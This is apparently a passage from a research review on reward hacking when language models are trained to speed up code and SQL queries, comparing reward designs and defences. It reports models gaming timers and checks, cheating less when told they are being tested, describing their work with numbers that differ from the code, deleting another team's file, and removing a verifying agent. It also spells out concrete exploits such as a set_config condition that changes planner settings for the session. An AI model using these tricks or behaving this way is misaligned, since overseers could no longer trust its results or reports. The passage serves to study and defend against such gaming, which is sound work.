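Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. The wide range of results shows that a capable model need not cheat often. But the benchmark covers ordinary agent work, so it is only indirect evidence about speed tasks. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

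In a smaller experiment from November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, one of the best performers, on a different set of environments designed to tempt agents into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Both rates are well above Gray Swan's 4.1%, so the choice of scenarios clearly affects how often models cheat.

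peralice also tried Fable 5.2 on a speed task, which was to make a graph-matching routine run faster. The task had known weaknesses, and peralice raised the target speed so that the model couldn't reach it easily. Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the function that the test timed, and tailored other optimisations to the test data. The first trick resembles what CUDA-L1's model did with streams more than a year earlier. Preparing data in advance can be legitimate if a program uses the result many times, but here it moved the cost to where the timer didn't count it.

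In one environment where Fable 5.2 often cheated, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 can recognise some tests without being told, a low cheating rate on those tests may understate how often it cheats elsewhere. The study took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

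A model's description of its own solution can mislead a reviewer. In the runs that the automatic grader flagged, the model's descriptions gave numbers that differed slightly but materially from those in the code. At first, peralice took these runs for false alarms because the descriptions seemed honest.

### Is cheating learned, and does it spread?

Several studies suggest that training can produce a general tendency to cheat, though none isolates the effect of rewarding speed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, from May 2026, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that judge the work. Some of the tasks involved improving performance. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

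The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. V3's training was more conventional, with less reinforcement learning, and included imitating good answers. On identical tasks, V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero cheated 23 times as often.

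This comparison covers only one pair of models, and they differ in more than the amount of reinforcement learning. V3 was also trained to follow instructions, which may have discouraged shortcuts. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to cheating, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 also went through it and had a cheating rate of zero. The behavior that training rewards and the quality of its checks probably matter more than whether it uses reinforcement learning.

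*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes 8,993 tasks in which cheating would do different amounts of harm. After training on examples of cheating where little was at stake, a model cheated much more often on tasks with serious consequences. The model learned from examples instead of from a reward. Another language model wrote the tasks, and human reviewers found that 88% of the scenarios that allowed cheating reliably worked as intended. InternetUA mentions a related result that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

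A model trained on database speed could carry a habit learned from a faulty timer into unrelated work. This hasn't been tested for exploits like CUDA-L1's.

Cheating can also spread between agents without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions promised to accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

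The effect carried over to new problems. Agents were next given a different problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat.

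These agents' weights never changed, so the results concern the effect of what a model sees in its prompt. They are directly relevant to CUDA-L1, whose prompts show the model earlier kernels with their scores. A kernel with a false speedup would look much like one of Vaid's accepted cheats, with a high score that the model could take as a recommendation. Li and colleagues did not measure how much their examples helped the timing exploit spread. But a team that fixes a timer halfway through such a run would also need to remove the old kernels or time them again. Vaid's evidence suggests that leaving them in the prompt with a warning label would not be enough.

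## What is known about models rewarded for fast queries?

Researchers have also trained language models to speed up database queries, with running time or estimated cost as part of the reward. No published study appears to describe one of these models raising its reward by changing planner settings, but most of them have little or no access to settings. In the best-documented systems, the model writes either hints or new SQL, and these allow different ways to game the reward.

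### Models that write hints

In *SEFRQO*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train language models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters to write hints for pg_hint_plan. A hint gives the order in which PostgreSQL should join the tables, and usually the method for each join and scan. For example, `Leading(a (b c))` makes PostgreSQL join b and c first, then join a to the result. These hints change the query plan but not the rows the query returns, so the model can't save time by leaving out part of the answer.

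The models first imitate plans that PostgreSQL chose for itself, which teaches them the format. GRPO training follows. The system times each query without a hint, then with each of the model's hints, and computes:

reward = tanh(ln(time without hint / time with hint))

The reward is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of the natural logarithm of the speedup, which keeps it between −1 and 1. For a speedup of s, the formula simplifies to (s² − 1) / (s² + 1). Doubling the speed gives a reward of 0.6, halving it gives −0.6, and an 18-fold speedup gives 0.99.

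This formula works fairly well on the earlier group of eight programs, one of which had a false speedup of 18. The program with the largest real speedup, 1.4, gets a reward of 0.32 against a group average of 0.27, so its advantage is +0.20. Its advantage was −0.34 when the reward was the raw speedup. The program with the false speedup still gets by far the largest advantage, +2.50.

A hint that does nothing earns a reward of about zero. PostgreSQL uses its default plan when a hint is invalid, and the reward has no separate penalty for invalid hints. A model that writes a long row of unmatched brackets therefore scores better than one whose valid hint slows the query down. Before fine-tuning, both models mostly wrote invalid hints or repeated PostgreSQL's own plan. The *Kevin* model similarly copied the PyTorch reference, but PostgreSQL's plan is often the best one available, in which case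 keeping it is the right decision.

Liu and colleagues trained on the Join Order Benchmark, which has 113 queries about films. They tested on CEB, a set of harder queries on the same film database, and on Stack, which uses data from Stack Overflow. Each test ran for 50 rounds, and the prompt included the best plan found so far for the query. The table shows how much running time the hints saved.

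| Model and training | CEB, all queries | CEB, only queries that got faster | Stack, all queries | Stack, only queries that got faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B, imitation | 53.93% | 56.76% | 40.10% | 43.29% |
| 3B, imitation and GRPO | 50.13% | 55.34% | 39.62% | 42.77% |
| 8B, imitation | 60.04% | 65.05% | 26.77% | 87.68% |
| 8B, imitation and GRPO | 48.36% | 61.28% | 32.58% | 93.57% |

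The paper's abstract gives the highest figure for each workload, 65.05% for CEB and 93.57% for Stack. Both figures exclude queries that did not get faster. Counting all the Stack queries lowers the Stack figure to 32.58%. The table also appears to use each query's best result from the 50 rounds, which favours lucky timings.

GRPO lowered three of the four results for all queries, so the speed reward added little here beyond what imitation had achieved. It helped the smaller model on its first attempt at CEB, before the prompt included any of the model's own earlier results.

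The reward also leaves out the time the language model takes to write the hint. For the smaller imitation-trained model on CEB, the average query time fell from 923 to 521 milliseconds, but writing the hint took about 236 milliseconds. Including that time reduces the saving from 44% to 18%.

### Models that rewrite the SQL

A model that rewrites the SQL can change the query's result as well as its running time, so the reward has to include a check that the new query is equivalent to the old one, meaning that it returns the same rows.

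In *E3-Rewrite*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) add up three weighted scores:

reward = a × equivalence + b × executability + c × max(0, (old cost − new cost) / old cost)

The first two scores are 0 or 1, and the costs are the planner's estimates. Training starts with the first two scores and adds the third later. The system first tests equivalence with a formal solver, which tries to determine whether the two queries return the same results on every possible database. If the solver can't determine this, a language model judges the pair. If that is also inconclusive, the system runs both queries on sample data.

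Because the reward adds its scores together, a wrong query can still earn credit for a low estimated cost. Suppose all three weights are 1, and a rewrite drops a join, returns the wrong rows and cuts the estimated cost by 95%. It earns 1.95, almost as much as the unchanged original, which earns 2. Chambon and colleagues found that a reward of this kind worked badly for code.

A model that can only write SQL can still game the estimated cost. Suppose a text column called `status` contains "active" in 90% of a million rows. PostgreSQL normally estimates that `status = 'active'` will match about 900,000 rows. Adding an empty string, as in `status || '' = 'active'`, doesn't change which rows match, but PostgreSQL usually has no statistics for `status || ''`, so it assumes that 0.5% of the rows, or 5,000, will match. The lower row estimate reduces the estimated cost of any later joins and sorts.

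Xu and colleagues' measurements suggest that such tricks did not dominate. They ran each query five times and averaged the middle three results. Average running time fell from 78.81 to 29.67 seconds on TPC-H, from 5.74 to 5.01 seconds on queries about films, and from 38.83 to 16.93 seconds on DSB, a variant of TPC-DS with more unevenly distributed data.

However, reinforcement learning accounts for only a small part of the TPC-H gain. Without it, the same system averaged 32.29 seconds, because the prompt already contained the execution plan and examples of good rewrites. The training mattered more for correctness, raising the share of rewrites equivalent to the original query from 90.1% to 99.6%.

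#### Rewarding the measured time

In *SPA*, Huang and Miao (2026) reward measured speed instead of estimated cost. A rewrite can earn credit for four things in turn: valid SQL, the same results as the original, a different execution plan and a shorter running time. The model writes 16 rewrites of each query, and credit for each step after the first becomes available only if at least half of the group has passed every earlier step. The speed credit depends on the speedup s:

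| Speedup | Speed credit |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.9 | tanh(ln(s / 0.9)) |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0 |
| Above 1.1 | tanh(ln(s / 1.1)) |

A speedup of 2 earns a reward of 0.54, while a speedup of 1.05 falls within the neutral band and earns nothing. The band filters out small timing errors, but a large false speedup still earns nearly a full point.

Huang and Miao trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They first trained the models to imitate 5,000 rewrites by stronger models, then used GRPO on 1,600 queries. A final round mixed 800 of the original queries with 800 slower versions that the model had written. The table gives average running times in seconds for the larger model and for GPT-5.4, which received the same prompts but no special training. The training did not use DSB or Stack.

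| Workload | Original queries | GPT-5.4 | SPA, 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPC-H | 57.00 | 38.36 | 32.73 |
| TPC-DS | 30.92 | 16.88 | 19.92 |
| DSB | 21.23 | 20.98 | 6.96 |
| Stack | 28.12 | 5.21 | 5.41 |

These averages count every invalid or non-equivalent rewrite at the original query's running time, so a wrong answer carries no penalty. On TPC-DS, only 68% of the larger model's valid rewrites passed the equivalence check.

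The averages also depend on very few queries. Judging from the reported percentages, TPC-H had 22 test queries, of which three became at least twice as fast. On the 39 DSB queries, the smaller model averaged 13.20 seconds with the full reward and 21.49 seconds without the credit for changing the plan. That difference adds up to about 323 seconds, and a single query that reached the 300-second limit could account for most of it. The result is therefore weak evidence that rewarding plan changes helps.

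Some of the gains are clearly real. One query adds up discounts on a manufacturer's products, counting only discounts well above the average for each product. GPT-5.4's version computed the average for all 50,238 products and then discarded all but 16, which made the query slightly slower. The trained model's version selected the manufacturer's products first, so the database averaged only 67 rows, and the query ran 28 times as fast.

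### The nearly identical query

Huang and Miao also guarded against a form of reward hacking in which the model returns the original query almost unchanged. Such a copy is valid SQL and gives the same results, so it passes both correctness checks without improving the query.

GRPO can strongly reinforce copying early in training. Suppose all 16 rewrites of a query are valid, but only four return the right rows, and all four are copies of the original. Because fewer than half of the rewrites are equivalent to the original, plan changes and speed earn no credit yet. Each copy gets an advantage of +1.73, and each failed attempt gets −0.58. *LASER* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a slow query gets a good relative score only because the rest of its group contains syntax errors.

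To discourage copies, Huang and Miao count the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the old query into the new one. A rewrite counts as a real change only if this number, called the Levenshtein distance, is more than 0.01 when divided by the length of the longer query. Their formula for the total reward omits this test, so it is unclear which credit a copy loses. They also don't report how often the model copied, with or without the test.

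The test rejects exact copies and very small edits, but cosmetic changes can easily pass. Adding the 12-character comment `/* faster */` to a 1,000-character query gives a distance of about 0.012, which is enough to pass. The test can also reject a useful edit. Changing `UNION` to `UNION ALL` adds only four characters, but if the result has no duplicates, it returns the same rows and can be faster because the database doesn't search a large result for duplicates.

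The check for a changed plan is a second defence, since adding a comment doesn't change the plan. But the check counts a plan with a different filter condition as changed. A model could add `price > 9` to a query that already requires `price > 10` and get credit for a plan that does the same work.

Neither test shows why a query became faster. A rewrite could remove a join that happens to filter out no rows in the training database and still pass every check, but it would return wrong answers once the data changed. The formal solver in *E3-Rewrite* should catch many such cases, whereas SPA only compares results on its training database.

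### Has a trained model won through planner settings?

There appears to be no published case, although one may exist in an obscure thesis, workshop paper or code repository. The nearest example involves SQL but not speed. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) describes training CodeGemma with GRPO to answer questions by writing SQL, with partial credit for partly correct results. When a question asked for the city where an athlete had won the most medals, CodeGemma returned every city where the athlete had won any. It then reused the same query for other athletes, changing only the name. A second model in the study, SQLCoder, did not do this.

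A model that can write only SQL can still game a reward. Whether it can do so by changing settings depends on how the system runs the SQL.

#### How far restricted outputs explain the absence

SEFRQO is restricted to hints that apply to one query at a time, and a faster plan is what its developers want.

The restriction is incomplete because pg_hint_plan also has a `Set` hint, which changes a setting while PostgreSQL plans that one query. A model could use it to lower `random_page_cost`. But the plans that SEFRQO's models imitate contain no such hints, and GRPO can reinforce a hint only if the model writes it. The change also ends when planning ends, so a `Set` hint can't give the query more memory when it runs.

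In the two systems that rewrite SQL, putting a `SET` command in front of the query would probably fail, because both systems check rewrites with `EXPLAIN` and PostgreSQL rejects `EXPLAIN SET` as a syntax error. *SQL-RewriteBench* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, explicitly requires a rewrite to be one complete SQL statement that can replace the original under the same conditions.

A single statement can still change a setting, however. PostgreSQL has a function for this, and a model could add the following condition to a query's `WHERE` clause:

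```sql
AND set_config('enable_nestloop', 'off', false) = 'off'
```

The condition is always true, so the query returns the same rows. PostgreSQL chooses the plan before it calls the function, so the new setting doesn't affect the first run, but it lasts for the rest of the session. In its final tests, SPA runs each query once as a warm-up and then averages three timed runs. If all four runs share a connection, PostgreSQL plans the timed runs with nested loops switched off. The rewrite has different text, a different plan and the same results, so it would pass all of SPA's checks. Nobody appears to have reported a model doing this, and a model would have to try it by chance before training could reinforce it.

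#### Systems that may change settings

Another reason for the absence is that developers who let a learning system change settings treat those changes as legitimate solutions. *AQORA* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trains a small neural network to improve queries in Spark SQL, which spreads each query over several machines. One of the network's permitted actions is to turn Spark's cost-based optimizer on or off, and at the start of training this is its only choice. The reward is the negative square root of the running time in seconds, with a small adjustment for moving extra data between machines.

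AQORA's network can therefore win by changing a setting, but its developers intended this. AQORA cut the total time for the Join Order Benchmark by 47.3% compared with Spark's defaults, on test queries that were not in its training set. The experiment does not show how much of that came from changing the setting, since the network can also reorder joins.

The same tests show that changing settings can speed up one set of queries and slow down another. He and colleagues compared AQORA with AutoSteer, which looks for optimizer rules to disable. Their percentages imply that AutoSteer took about 5.3 times as long as Spark's defaults on the Join Order Benchmark, but only about a third as long on Stack. They say that AutoSteer tends to disable rules that take a lot of planning time, which often backfires on complex queries. This shows poor generalisation and doesn't prove gaming, but the two would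 be hard to tell apart if the reward were measured only on queries like those in Stack.

#### Few people have looked

The lack of a published case is weak evidence that models would not game a reward this way. Neither *SEFRQO* nor *E3-Rewrite* discusses reward hacking. In both, reinforcement learning improved measured speed only slightly, so the models may have had few opportunities to discover an exploit. The kernel models in the previous section trained under much stronger optimization pressure. GitHub users found one of CUDA-L1's exploits only after its developers released the code.

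A direct test would be cheap. Huang and Miao trained their larger model in about 25 hours for $52, and a similar experiment could allow `SET` commands and record how the model used them. There are also public training environments, such as *sql-optim-env*, an undated hobby project that rewards measured speedups and correct results on DuckDB, a small open-source database.

### Settings that researchers changed themselves

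The best evidence that planner settings can create misleading speedups comes from human mistakes. *Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?* (Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger, 2023) found that studies of learned query optimizers, most of which are small neural networks that choose plans, had used very different PostgreSQL settings. The optimizer Balsa ran with a `work_mem` of 4 gigabytes, while another, Bao, kept the default of 4 megabytes. Two others restricted or disabled parallel workers.

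Several studies had also switched off PostgreSQL's genetic query optimizer. PostgreSQL normally uses this optimizer for queries that join 12 or more tables, because they have too many possible join orders for the planner to consider them all. The optimizer tries a sample of join orders and repeatedly combines the better ones.

Balsa and a related system had also disabled bitmap scans and TID scans, with no reason given. A bitmap scan uses an index to list the pages that contain matching rows, then reads those pages in order. A TID scan fetches rows directly by their physical location. Lehmann and colleagues measured how these changes affected results on the Join Order Benchmark when no learned optimizer was used.

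| Switched off | Queries that became slower | Queries that became faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic query optimizer | 24b (9.9 times), 26c (2.2), 28a (2.1), 28b (1.7) | 30a (1.6 times) |
| Bitmap and TID scans | 30c (2.4 times), 28b (1.9), 15c (1.5) | 28a (5.5 times), 7c (2.0), 30a (1.8) |

The first row lists every query with a statistically significant change. The second row lists only the largest of the 24 significant changes of more than a quarter of a second. Queries 28a and 28b join the same tables and differ only in their filters, yet disabling the scans made one much faster and the other slower.

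If a study switches off PostgreSQL's genetic optimizer for the baseline, a learned optimizer could get credit for undoing that change. Query 24b takes 28 milliseconds normally and 272 with the genetic optimizer off, so a model that only finds PostgreSQL's usual plan would appear to make it 9.9 times faster. The difference of about a quarter of a second would hardly affect the benchmark's total running time, but the speedup could dominate an average of speedups.

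The same study found that a warm cache made a query's second run 14.6% faster than its first, on average. SEFRQO times the unhinted query before the hinted ones, so if the cache starts cold, a useless hint could earn a reward of about 0.16. GRPO would cancel most of this error, because every hint in the group has the same baseline and gets a similar bonus.

When Lehmann and colleagues tested five learned optimizers under common conditions, none consistently beat PostgreSQL. On the easiest train-test split of the Join Order Benchmark, PostgreSQL ran the test queries in about 30 seconds, while Balsa's plans took 134 seconds. But the team also changed how some of the systems trained, so the settings alone may not explain why the earlier results looked better.

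#### The genetic optimizer in RELOAD

In *RELOAD*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) also switched off the genetic optimizer in all their PostgreSQL experiments. They cite compatibility with pg_hint_plan and standard benchmarking practice.

The first reason makes sense when a learned optimizer sets the whole join order, because the genetic optimizer then has nothing to choose. Lehmann and colleagues also switched it off in that case, but left it on for PostgreSQL's own plans and for Bao, which relies on PostgreSQL to choose the join order. Lee and colleagues appear to have switched it off for the PostgreSQL baseline as well. Their second reason shows only that the practice is common.

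The effect on RELOAD's main result, a 1.55-fold speedup over PostgreSQL's plans on the Join Order Benchmark's test queries, is probably small. Lehmann and colleagues used the same PostgreSQL version as RELOAD (12.5) and similar memory settings. They found five affected queries, and only 26c is among RELOAD's 26 test queries. The other four are in its training set, so the comparison with PostgreSQL is more doubtful there. The training reward is less likely to be affected, because it is the negative of the running time and does not depend on the baseline.

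## Which reward designs and restrictions make gaming harder?

### Correctness before speed

The usual first defence is to check that an output is correct before giving it any credit for speed. *LASER*, released in April 2026 by researchers at Zhejiang University and ByteDance, uses this rule to train models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to rewrite SQL. The reward depends on how far a rewrite gets, where s is its speedup:

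| Rewrite | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| The answer contains no SQL | −3 |
| The SQL fails to run | −2.5 |
| It returns the wrong rows | −1.5 |
| It returns the right rows but is slower | tanh(ln s), between −1 and 0 |
| It returns the right rows and is faster | 3 × tanh(ln s), between 0 and 3 |

Under this reward, a wrong query always earns less than a correct one, however fast it runs. The rewrite that drops a join earns −1.5, while the unchanged original earns 0. Under the summed reward in *E3-Rewrite*, the same rewrite could earn 1.95.

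Even with the penalties, the larger model's rewrites returned the right rows for only 83% of queries on DSB and 77% on TPC-DS. The check, like SPA's, compares results on only one database.

A correctness check doesn't catch changed settings, because the query still returns the right rows. Suppose a model trained on this reward could switch off nested loops, and did so for the two queries from *Bao*. Query 16b runs three times faster and earns 2.4. Query 24b runs almost fifty times slower and loses only about 1. The average reward is +0.7, even though the total running time is much longer. Without the factor of 3 for faster queries, the average would be −0.1.

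#### Credit for merely being valid

These tiers don't stop GRPO from favouring a slow query when the rest of its group is worse. If seven of eight rewrites contain syntax errors and the eighth is correct but runs at half the original query's speed, the slow one gets the maximum advantage of +2.65. A rewrite that triples the speed gets the same advantage if the other seven are copies of the original.

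*LASER* tries to fix this by adding a fixed reference point to the comparison:

score = ½ × (r − μ) / σ + ½ × √G × (r − b) / 3

Here r is the rewrite's reward, μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, G is the number of rewrites in the group, and b is the reference point, set to zero. Training then subtracts the group's average score from each score to get the advantage.

| Group of eight | Reward of the best rewrite | Its advantage in ordinary GRPO | Its advantage in LASER |
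| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven syntax errors, one correct rewrite at half speed | −0.6 | +2.65 | +2.11 |
| Seven copies of the original, one rewrite three times as fast | 2.4 | +2.65 | +2.31 |

The slow rewrite still gets a large positive advantage. Every score in the group contains the same b, so the last step cancels it and the reference point has no effect. The only remaining effect is a somewhat larger advantage for groups with bigger differences in reward. To stop slow queries from gaining, a developer would have to cap their advantage at zero, but the model would then learn less from its first valid rewrites of a hard query.

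The change may still have helped. When the team trained without it, the average running time on DSB rose from 10.40 to 13.40 seconds and the share of equivalent rewrites fell from 83% to 75%. But DSB has only 37 query templates, so a few queries could account for both differences.

A strict reward also wastes samples on queries that the model can't yet rewrite. The LASER training system first samples a few rewrites of every query, then takes most of its remaining samples from queries where every rewrite failed, the model was uncertain or the rewards varied widely. Without this way of allocating samples, the average time on DSB was 16.57 seconds.

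#### Trying out a reward before training

Developers can compare reward designs without training a model on each. Chambon and colleagues used each candidate reward to score stored human programs of known speed and checked whether better programs earned more. When a reward rose more consistently with program quality, the 7B model trained on it tended to write more programs that were both fast and correct (rank correlation 0.79).

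All the human programs were honest attempts, so the test could show that a reward was too noisy or too strict, but not that a model could game it. A database team could add known exploits to the stored answers, such as a query that only raises `work_mem`, and check what reward each would get.

Making the speed requirement too strict can lead a model to write fewer correct programs. Chambon and colleagues tried time limits based on how long human-written programs took on each test. These limits made the model's programs faster but reduced the share of correct ones by roughly 17–27%.

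### Limiting what the model can change

The most direct way to stop a model from gaming a setting is to prevent the model from changing it. A blacklist like OtterTune's blocks only the settings that somebody thought to list. An allow-list permits a few named settings and rejects all others, including any that a later version of the database adds. For read-only queries, it might contain the planner switches, `random_page_cost`, and `work_mem` up to a fixed limit.

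The function `set_config` can change a setting from inside an ordinary query, so searching the model's SQL for the word `SET` is not enough to enforce the list of permitted settings. It is safer to have the model give its chosen settings separately, in a fixed format, and let the testing system apply them. AgenticDB's Validator checks proposed settings in a similar way. However, even a permitted setting can make one query faster and many others slower.

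#### Only valid join orders

The database company Databricks has tested a much narrower set of choices. In *Are LLM agents good at join order optimization?*, Liang, Marcus and colleagues describe an agent that can only propose an order for joining a query's tables. A formal grammar limits the model's output to valid join orders. The agent therefore can't drop a table, leave out a filter or change a memory limit, and every order it proposes returns the same rows.

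The system runs each proposal and gives the agent the running time and the number of rows at each step. It stops any run that takes longer than the original query, which limits the time lost to a bad plan. The agent's weights stay fixed, so this is a search for good plans, not reinforcement learning, but a training system could use the same time limit.

On the Join Order Benchmark, with the data enlarged tenfold, the agent tried 15 join orders for each of the 113 queries. Its best orders were on average 1.288 times as fast as those of the Databricks optimizer (a geometric mean), and about 80% of the queries improved. The 90th-percentile running time fell by 41%. The agent also beat an optimizer given the exact number of rows at every step, which is impractical to obtain in normal use.

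The gains seem to come from better plans. Zhang, Liang and colleagues, in *How Do LLM Agents Think Through SQL Join Orders?*, looked at three of the queries:

| Query | Tables | Default order | Agent's order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5b | 5 | 2,543 ms | 524 ms |
| 19d | 10 | 6,590 ms | 2,044 ms |
| 28b | 14 | 3,431 ms | 1,832 ms |

In query 5b, which looks for American films released on VHS, the agent started with the table of release notes. Three text filters on that table leave very few rows, but optimizers estimate the effect of such filters poorly. In query 28b, the agent changed one part of the order at a time and found its best plan on the eleventh attempt.

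The grammar can't prevent lucky timings. The best time for query 28b during the search was 1,691 milliseconds, about 8% less than the verified time in the table.

#### What a narrow choice leaves out

The main argument against such restrictions is that they also exclude real improvements. The Databricks agent can't add an index, raise a memory limit that is too low or rewrite the query. In one example from *LASER*, a query calculated total sales for each product category twice, once for its main result and once to find the average. The trained model rewrote it to do the calculation once, which cut the running time from more than 30 seconds to about 10. Changing the join order alone could not have removed the repeated calculation.

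In Pavlo's measurements, tuning options for individual queries saved far less time than tuning them together with indexes and server settings. Restricting a model to query options makes sense for training it to plan queries, but these results suggest that someone who wants the fastest possible server would give up most of the available gain.

### Small edits instead of full rewrites

When the output is a program, developers can let the model edit only one marked section of the file. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten problems in computer systems. They used search systems in which a language model repeatedly proposes a program, an evaluator scores it, and the better programs go into later prompts. As with the Databricks agent, the models' weights did not change.

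Full rewrites let the models remove constraints. In a task about placing language models on GPUs with limited memory, a rewritten program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on as if there were no limit. In a task about finding cheap routes for copying data between cloud regions, a rewritten program left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90%. With small edits, the memory limit could stay outside the section that the model was allowed to change.

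Cheng and colleagues report that full rewrites made reward hacking more frequent and harder to spot, but they give examples rather than rates. They advise starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more varied ideas. Before allowing them, developers should move any code that the model doesn't need to change out of the file.

Limiting a model to small edits can't prevent an exploit that lies within the model's own part of the job. In another of the ten tasks, the program had to spread work evenly across GPUs for a mixture-of-experts model, a language model divided into sub-networks called experts. One program scored well by giving 97% of the experts zero weight, which made the remaining work easy to balance. Deciding how to treat each expert was the program's job, so a restriction on edits would not have prevented this. The team instead required at least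 one copy of every expert. With that rule in place, the best program still rearranged the experts in 1.51 milliseconds, compared with 19.5 for the fastest existing version, and balanced the load equally well.

A different search tried to improve a team of AI agents that wrote software together. The team's score fell with each failure that a language model found in its work, including failures of verification. When the search could change which agents were on the team, it removed the one that did the verification. The resulting team completed 30% of its software tasks, compared with 40% for the original team and 53% for the best team from a more restricted search.

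Small edits have also worked for database plans. In *Making Databases Faster with LLM Evolutionary Sampling*, Erol, Hao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 edit execution plans for DataFusion, an open-source query engine. The model wrote short patches, such as swapping the two inputs of a join, mainly because writing out a whole plan took too much text and often introduced errors. A patched plan counted only if it ran and returned the same output as the original. The best plan was 4.78 times as fast as the original, but the median speedup was only 1.05 to 1.12 times, depending on the benchmark and search method.

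### Charging for memory

A model that is allowed to use more memory will do so whenever it saves time, unless the reward penalizes memory use. Suppose the reward is the natural logarithm of the speedup, minus 0.05 for each extra multiple of the baseline's memory. Halving the running time gives ln 2, or about 0.69, before the memory penalty. The table shows the reward after the penalty.

| Memory compared with the baseline | Charge | Reward for halving the time |
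| --- | --- | --- |
| Same | 0 | +0.69 |
| 2 times | 0.05 | +0.64 |
| 4 times | 0.15 | +0.54 |
| 8 times | 0.35 | +0.34 |
| 16 times | 0.75 | −0.06 |

When the reward includes a penalty for memory use, the model can still gain by doubling its memory, but no longer by increasing it sixteenfold.

The charge also depends heavily on the baseline. In the earlier example of a large report, raising `work_mem` 256-fold, from 4 MB to 1 GB, made the report three times as fast. The charge would be 12.75, against a gain of only 1.10. If the server had started at 256 MB, the charge for the same final setting would be 0.15. A charge per gigabyte would avoid this problem. The system should also charge for the memory the query actually uses, not for the value of `work_mem`.

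*Afterburner* uses a different measure for some of its training, a program's memory use added up over its running time. By this measure, halving the time exactly offsets doubling the memory. The sort in this report's example would go from using 4 MB for 12 seconds to 0.9 GB for 4 seconds, and its total would rise about 75-fold. Treating that change as worse might be right on a crowded server, but not on an idle one.

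The reward formula in *Afterburner* also limits the penalty for using more memory. The efficiency score can't fall below −1, and using three times as much memory already brings it to −0.96, so using 75 times as much lowers it only slightly further. After training, 10.33% of the model's solutions used more memory than every human solution, up from 0.33% before training. Part of that rise comes from problems the original model couldn't solve.

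Someone still has to decide how much the reward should penalize memory use. The people who run the server know how much spare memory it has and how many users share it, but the people who train the model often don't. Even for their own goals, Cheng and colleagues couldn't easily decide how much an even workload was worth compared with a faster algorithm. For another task, they describe the score as an equal mix of two goals, but their formula gives one a weight of 0.95 and the other 0.05. They suggest showing people pairs of solutions and inferring the weights from the ones they choose.

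A fixed memory limit is simpler. In the example with 100 simultaneous users, each sort's fair share was 240 MB, so the trainer could cap each sort at that amount. The model would then have no incentive to use less than the limit, and it could never use spare memory to speed up a single large report.

A penalty for resource use also covers only the resources that the system measures. If the reward penalizes memory use but not processor use, the model may learn to use more parallel workers instead. Some risks, such as losing confirmed transactions, can't sensibly be converted into seconds, so it is better to ban the settings that create them.

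### Equal conditions

Milestones and clipped rewards limit how much reward a model can get from a false running time. Running the baseline and the candidate under the same conditions can prevent some false times.

Erol and colleagues ran every plan in a new sandbox, an isolated copy of the system with four processors and 4 GB of memory. They kept the data in memory to avoid disk delays, and deleted the sandbox after each run so that no cached data or leftover settings could affect the next one. They ran each plan 50 times this way and kept the shortest time, which varied less between repeated tests than the mean or median did.

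This procedure prevents one candidate from inheriting another's settings, but with up to 20 candidate plans per query and 50 runs of each, a single query can need 1,000 sandboxes. Reinforcement learning needs far more measurements, so trainers will usually have to open a new connection and restore the settings before each run instead of using a new sandbox, and repeat each measurement fewer times. Scoring a plan by the shortest of its 50 times also overrates plans that are usually slow but occasionally fast.

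A candidate can include its own settings even when it runs in a clean sandbox. To measure planning alone, the trainer can also run the original query under those settings.

That rule lets the model cheat in a new way, because it now controls the baseline's settings. The model could switch off nested loops, which slows the original query 24b, and use a hint to turn them back on for its own version. Its query would run at the normal speed but appear almost fifty times as fast as the baseline.

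The trainer can close this gap by timing the original query twice, once under its normal settings and once under the candidate's, and using the shorter time as the baseline. The model then earns nothing for changing settings in a way that speeds up both queries or slows down the original. This takes an extra run for each new combination of settings, and it doesn't reward the model for finding good settings.

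### Telling the model not to cheat

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction in the prompt. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven AI agents in August 2026. The agents had to build models that predict values in a table. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on new data. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a typical answer for each one instead of learning to predict it.

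The team ran every task with and without a rule that warned against such shortcuts. Two language models then judged whether the agent's final solution was reward hacking.

| Agent | Reward hacking without the rule | Reward hacking with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
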